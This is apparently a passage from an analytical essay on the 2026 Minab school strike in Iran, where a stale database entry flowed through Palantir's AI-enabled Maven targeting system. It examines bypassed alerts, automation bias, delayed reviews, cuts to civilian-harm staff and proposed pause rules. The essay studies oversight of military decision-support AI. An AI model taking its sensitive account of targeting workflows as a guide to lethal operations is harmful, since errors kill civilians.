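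Counts of the dead range from about 155 to 182. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, CNN, July). In a U.S. Senate letter of 13 July 2026, 25 Democrats cited reports of at least 175 dead, about 120 of them children.

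The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by 26 November, when O'Connor (2026) reviewed the case for Newsweek in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command (CENTCOM), has testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. Most of what follows therefore comes from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters, and the inquiry could contradict them. The officials blame stale data. None of them describes a system that changed its own model during the war, so Minab is evidence about decision-support software and the records it uses, not about in situ learning.

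### How an old entry became a target

American forces prepare many fixed targets years before a war. Specialist analysts designate a building, several layers of officials check the designation, and the entry then goes into a database. A former senior defence official said the entry may then go unchecked until commanders consider a strike, according to Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*.

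The central database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that its automated replacement is years late and that at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site in Minab had changed from a naval facility into a school. The analyst recorded this in a digital tool with no link to the target database, so the note never reached the commanders.

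Others reviewed the site several more times in the following years, and the entry stayed the same. Repeated review sounds safer than it may be. If each review has a 50 per cent chance of catching an error and the reviews are independent, the chance that four of them all miss it is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 6 per cent

But if all four reviewers consult the same entry and the same old picture, the later reviews barely reduce the chance of a miss, which stays close to 50 per cent. The analyst's note could have given the reviewers separate evidence if they had seen it. Kaine (2026), one of the senators who signed the letter, later asked the Pentagon what formal procedures let analysts report a concern about a target and trigger a new review. If no such procedure exists, a correction depends on the analyst knowing whom to contact.

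The database did contain a different kind of warning. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly alerted officials to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). These alerts reached the right people but indicated only that information was old, and most old entries for naval bases are probably still correct. The 2019 note identified a school. A commander who had seen it beside the alert would have found the alert much harder to bypass.

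The site then entered the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite and drone pictures, radar signals, intercepted communications and intelligence records on one screen. It grew out of Project Maven, whose first models only found objects in drone video. Planners can use the newer system to generate lists of targets, rank them and match each to a weapon. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the software gained Anthropic's language model Claude in late 2024, and that the combination can produce a new list within minutes.

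Bloomberg reported that Maven's recommended targets on the first day included the school, because military records still labelled it a Revolutionary Guard facility. According to EconoTimes' summary of Bloomberg's investigation, people involved in the internal review said some CENTCOM staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much.

A person still had to approve the strike. Pentagon policy requires people to select all targets, and nobody has reported that the software ordered or carried out this attack. CENTCOM reviewed targets before the campaign, but according to The Decoder, a further check of the underlying intelligence, known as target vetting, is optional, and it is unclear whether anyone ordered that check. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign.

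The planners also had far more time than an operator with 36 seconds. The senators point out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. If CENTCOM had 2,000 entries with outdated pictures and each took half an hour to check, 25 analysts could have finished in a 40-hour week. The number may have been larger, but a side that chooses to start a war has time to check entries while it prepares.

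### Human error or reliance on AI

Early accounts of the Iran school strike blamed people. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), published by Semafor in March, reported that officials had missed subtle changes in satellite pictures, and that analysts had missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Its sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, expected AI to do better at this task because it can compare old and new pictures in detail while searching the internet. Officials also told The New York Times that month that the cause was probably "human error in wartime" and not new technology.

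Other writers stress how the software was used. Defense One (2026) argues that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate each step. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that even if AI did not create the faulty intelligence, it brought that intelligence into decisions at unprecedented speed and left fewer opportunities to verify it.

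These explanations are compatible. People created the entry, failed to update it and overrode the alerts. Bloomberg later reported automation bias among some staff as well, which Albergotti's sources in March did not describe. The two sides mainly disagree about whether the school would have survived a slower campaign that used the same database. Nobody can know, since a careful human planner working from the old entry might also have targeted the school.

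Speed can matter even if AI caused none of the errors. The expected number of wrongful strikes before a correction takes effect is

strikes per day × share of entries with the fault × days until the correction

American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 342 a day, according to a White House count that Klare cites. If one entry in 500 had the same fault as Minab's and a correction took a week, forces would hit about five such sites before it arrived. At a tenth of the pace, they would hit about one every two weeks, and the correction would often arrive before they hit a second. A force that strikes ten times as fast must therefore find and correct errors ten times as fast, or make a tenth as many per strike, to do no more harm before a correction arrives.

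### What happened to the lesson

Officials knew the basic cause within days. "It was obviously old info," one of CNN's sources said. But knowing the cause does little to prevent another such error unless that knowledge reaches the people who choose the next target and the people who maintain the database.

After a strike, American analysts normally do a battle damage assessment in three stages. The first two establish whether the weapon hit and damaged its intended target, and analysts completed them within a week of the Minab strike. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, study all the relevant pictures and other intelligence to explain what happened. Cohen's sources said the Pentagon had still not ordered this stage by early July, a delay they called unprecedented for a noteworthy strike.

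Investigators in a separate inquiry, announced in March, interviewed service members involved in the strike. Cohen's sources say that CENTCOM "locked down" the interviews and let only a handful of officers see them, although they could have helped commanders still launching strikes on Iran avoid similar mistakes. The officer leading the inquiry submitted a report in April, and it stayed with CENTCOM.

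A US official gave CNN a different explanation. The official said that the inquiry superseded the third stage because the case needed a body independent of CENTCOM and of agencies with a role in the strike, and that it then took longer because the failures went back years and involved several layers. The argument for independence has some merit, since the Defense Intelligence Agency oversees the target database and would have been investigating its own entry. But the agency is also responsible for correcting similar entries, and it could have searched for them without judging who was at fault. One of Cohen's sources said that the inquiry and the review could have run in parallel.

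Staff may also have had reason to avoid reporting bad news. A year earlier, the agency's assessment of American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites had contradicted President Trump's claim that they had "obliterated" Iran's capabilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the White House were angry, and the agency's director later lost his job. One anonymous source linked the missing review to a wish to avoid a repeat. This is one person's interpretation of other people's motives, but the dismissal is public, and analysts elsewhere in the organisation could take it as a warning.

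### The changes to Maven

After the strike, CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes, including to Maven itself, according to a Bloomberg report that The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) summarises. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts decide whether a building has a military or civilian use. Analysts also receive more public information about civilian activity near targets, and CENTCOM has strengthened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

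The Pentagon argues that software that helped pass on an old mistake can also help people catch the next one, while commanders still make the decision. This is plausible for an error like the one at Minab. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, and an automated search could have shown a reviewer its website in seconds. Such checks can also cover every entry, which a small team of analysts cannot do.

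Yet Maven cannot by itself correct outdated information in the military's authoritative databases. If it flags a mislabelled school, a person must still get the official entry changed. Otherwise the school will reappear the next time a planner builds a target list, and its safety will depend on Maven flagging it again and someone heeding the flag. Planners who use the database through other software would see the old entry without a flag.

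Maven should not rewrite the database by itself, because Iran could mark a missile depot as a school on a public map, and software might relabel a real school as a barracks. A person should approve each change, but quickly, and the disputed site should stay off every target list until they decide. No public account describes such a rule.

More flags can also repeat the problem with the old alerts. If the new checks flag 2,000 sites and 50 of them are civilian, a reviewer finds nothing wrong 39 times out of 40 and may soon begin to clear flags without looking. Commanders in a hurry could also bypass the new warnings, as they reportedly bypassed the old ones. A setting that blocks the strike until someone confirms the building's current use would be harder to ignore than a warning, but commanders would lose some valid targets while they waited.

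Published figures on Maven's accuracy don't show how well the new checks work. Air Force Times reports 2024 Pentagon data in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Human analysts were correct 84 per cent of the time. Maven's overall figure is lower than the 80 per cent that officials gave after the first retraining in 2017, so the two probably come from different tests. Both measure how well Maven recognises objects in pictures, so they don't explain what happened at Minab, where Maven took the site's label from a record. Newer models may also do better. To test the new checks, the Pentagon could plant 200 known errors in a copy of the database, including schools and clinics still labelled as the bases they used to be, and count how many reach the final target list.

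### Maven and civilian deaths in Somalia

Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is less about whether a human or a machine decides than "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". The monitoring group Airwars has tried to do some of that checking from outside. Its *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) compares American strikes in Somalia before and after December 2017, when Maven arrived at the Baledogle airbase, according to Manson's history of the project. Manson says Maven arrived in Iraq and Syria the same month, which may explain why officials disagree about where it was first deployed.

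Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the study's figures for the two years on either side of Maven's arrival, and the deaths per strike can be calculated from them.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
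| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths rose by a factor of 3.2, mostly because there were 2.4 times as many strikes. At the earlier average number of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths reflect a higher average per strike, which a few very deadly attacks could explain.

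The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, by about six or seven percentage points. With so few strikes in the earlier period, the standard error of that difference is about five points, so chance alone could have produced it.

Even a clear rise would not show that Maven caused it. Shortly before Maven arrived, Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", where strikes no longer had to meet an earlier standard of near certainty. Kraus recounts that some American special operators in Somalia also disconnected the software at first, so the later figures include strikes made without it. Nobody outside the military knows how many, and the military may not know either. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying the military had "no way of knowing" whether specific strikes had used AI.

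Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, and the data support that modest claim. The Intercept's version is headlined *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The headline gets the order of events right, but readers could easily take it to mean that AI caused the rise. To determine whether Maven affected civilian deaths, researchers would need a record of which strikes used it, what it displayed and whom each strike killed. A military would need the same record to correct the system.

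A case from Syria shows how a possible error can go unacknowledged and so never lead to a correction. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a passenger, a farm labourer called Barakat, who says they were on their way home from work. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat is right, Maven correctly detected the vehicle, but people misjudged the men inside it. As long as the official record treats the men as legitimate targets, there is no acknowledged error to report to the developers or to the commanders who use Maven's detections.

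### The people who check for civilian harm

The Pentagon has cut most of the staff who investigate such claims. Its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress wrote into law in 2022, went from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, The Intercept (2026) reported in July. The centre also scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and began to develop an AI assistant to speed up assessments. The assistant may help the remaining staff read more reports, but without the old records they will find it harder to notice when the same kind of mistake recurs.

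Cuts also affected the civilian-harm staff at CENTCOM, which runs the war. Bloomberg reported that these specialists did not assess the Minab site before the strike, and it linked their absence to the cuts and to decisions about the team's role. A former Pentagon official told the Associated Press that the strike was a natural result of these changes, according to the Daily Herald. Former officials who objected to the cuts may be inclined to see a connection, and specialists working from the same entry could also have missed the school. Still, their job was to check for civilians near a target, and this school was easy to find.

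In May, The Intercept (2026) reported that the Pentagon's watchdog had found that the department "may not comply" with the civilian-harm policy that federal law requires it to have. Officials at the Joint Staff and the regional commands told the watchdog that the cuts also increased the risk to American personnel and missions.

### Pressure for speed

In January 2026, just over a month before the war, Hegseth announced an "AI-first" strategy for American military dominance. After the war began, Cooper praised AI tools for letting leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". Speed is an advantage against a mobile missile launcher, which may leave within minutes, but much less of one against a building that has stood in the same place for over ten years.

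Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success. If officials report progress as the number of targets struck, analysts have less reason to correct the target list, because removing a doubtful site lowers the count and keeping it requires no explanation unless the strike goes wrong. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that forces had mostly exhausted the list of designated targets in Iran, which gives staff another reason to keep doubtful sites on it.

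### Dependence on contractors

Corrections to Maven also depend on companies, because Palantir builds and modifies the system and other suppliers provide its language models. Klare reports that by May 2026 the Pentagon had barred Anthropic from military work because it refused to support autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and had recruited other companies, including OpenAI, to replace it. Replacing a language model can introduce new mistakes, as updating the drone's model can, so testers have to repeat any checks that depended on the old one.

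Contractors can also speed up a correction. Palantir helped to change Maven within months, while the government's replacement for its 1980s database remained years behind schedule. But neither Palantir nor CENTCOM controls that database, so the quickest fix available was to change the software that displays its old entries. In March the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", which secures long-term funding. That funding will probably make Maven easier to improve without fixing the database records it displays.

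### Whether grave harm should trigger a pause

After Minab, no rule required CENTCOM to stop using Maven or to re-check similar targets. Brian Hudson proposes such a rule in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article for Foreign Policy In Focus. Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would trigger a temporary suspension of the AI system in comparable missions, an independent review of its data and of the approval process, and a public explanation. Hudson borrows the idea from software engineers, who set an "error budget" for a service and stop releasing new versions when failures exceed it. The ICRC makes the milder recommendation that armed forces re-test or suspend AI systems when concerns arise about their reliability or legality.

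Directive 3000.09 largely leaves out software that supports target development and recommends attacks. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would direct the Pentagon to extend its AI policy to such software, but it would not require a pause after a disaster.

A commander could object that suspending Maven in the middle of a war might make civilians less safe. Planners would fall back on older tools that lack the new checks and draw on the same database, where the school would still be labeled as military. An enemy would also have a reason to fabricate reports of civilian deaths if each report could shut the system down. Requiring credible evidence helps with false reports, but strikes would continue while investigators gathered it.

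A pause limited to the strikes affected by the fault, rather than all use of the software, would avoid much of this. After Minab, CENTCOM could have kept using Maven against launchers and ships that someone was watching at the time, while holding back strikes on any building whose file contained only old pictures until an analyst had looked at a recent picture. It could have done this without waiting for the inquiry, since officials reportedly knew within days that old information was to blame.
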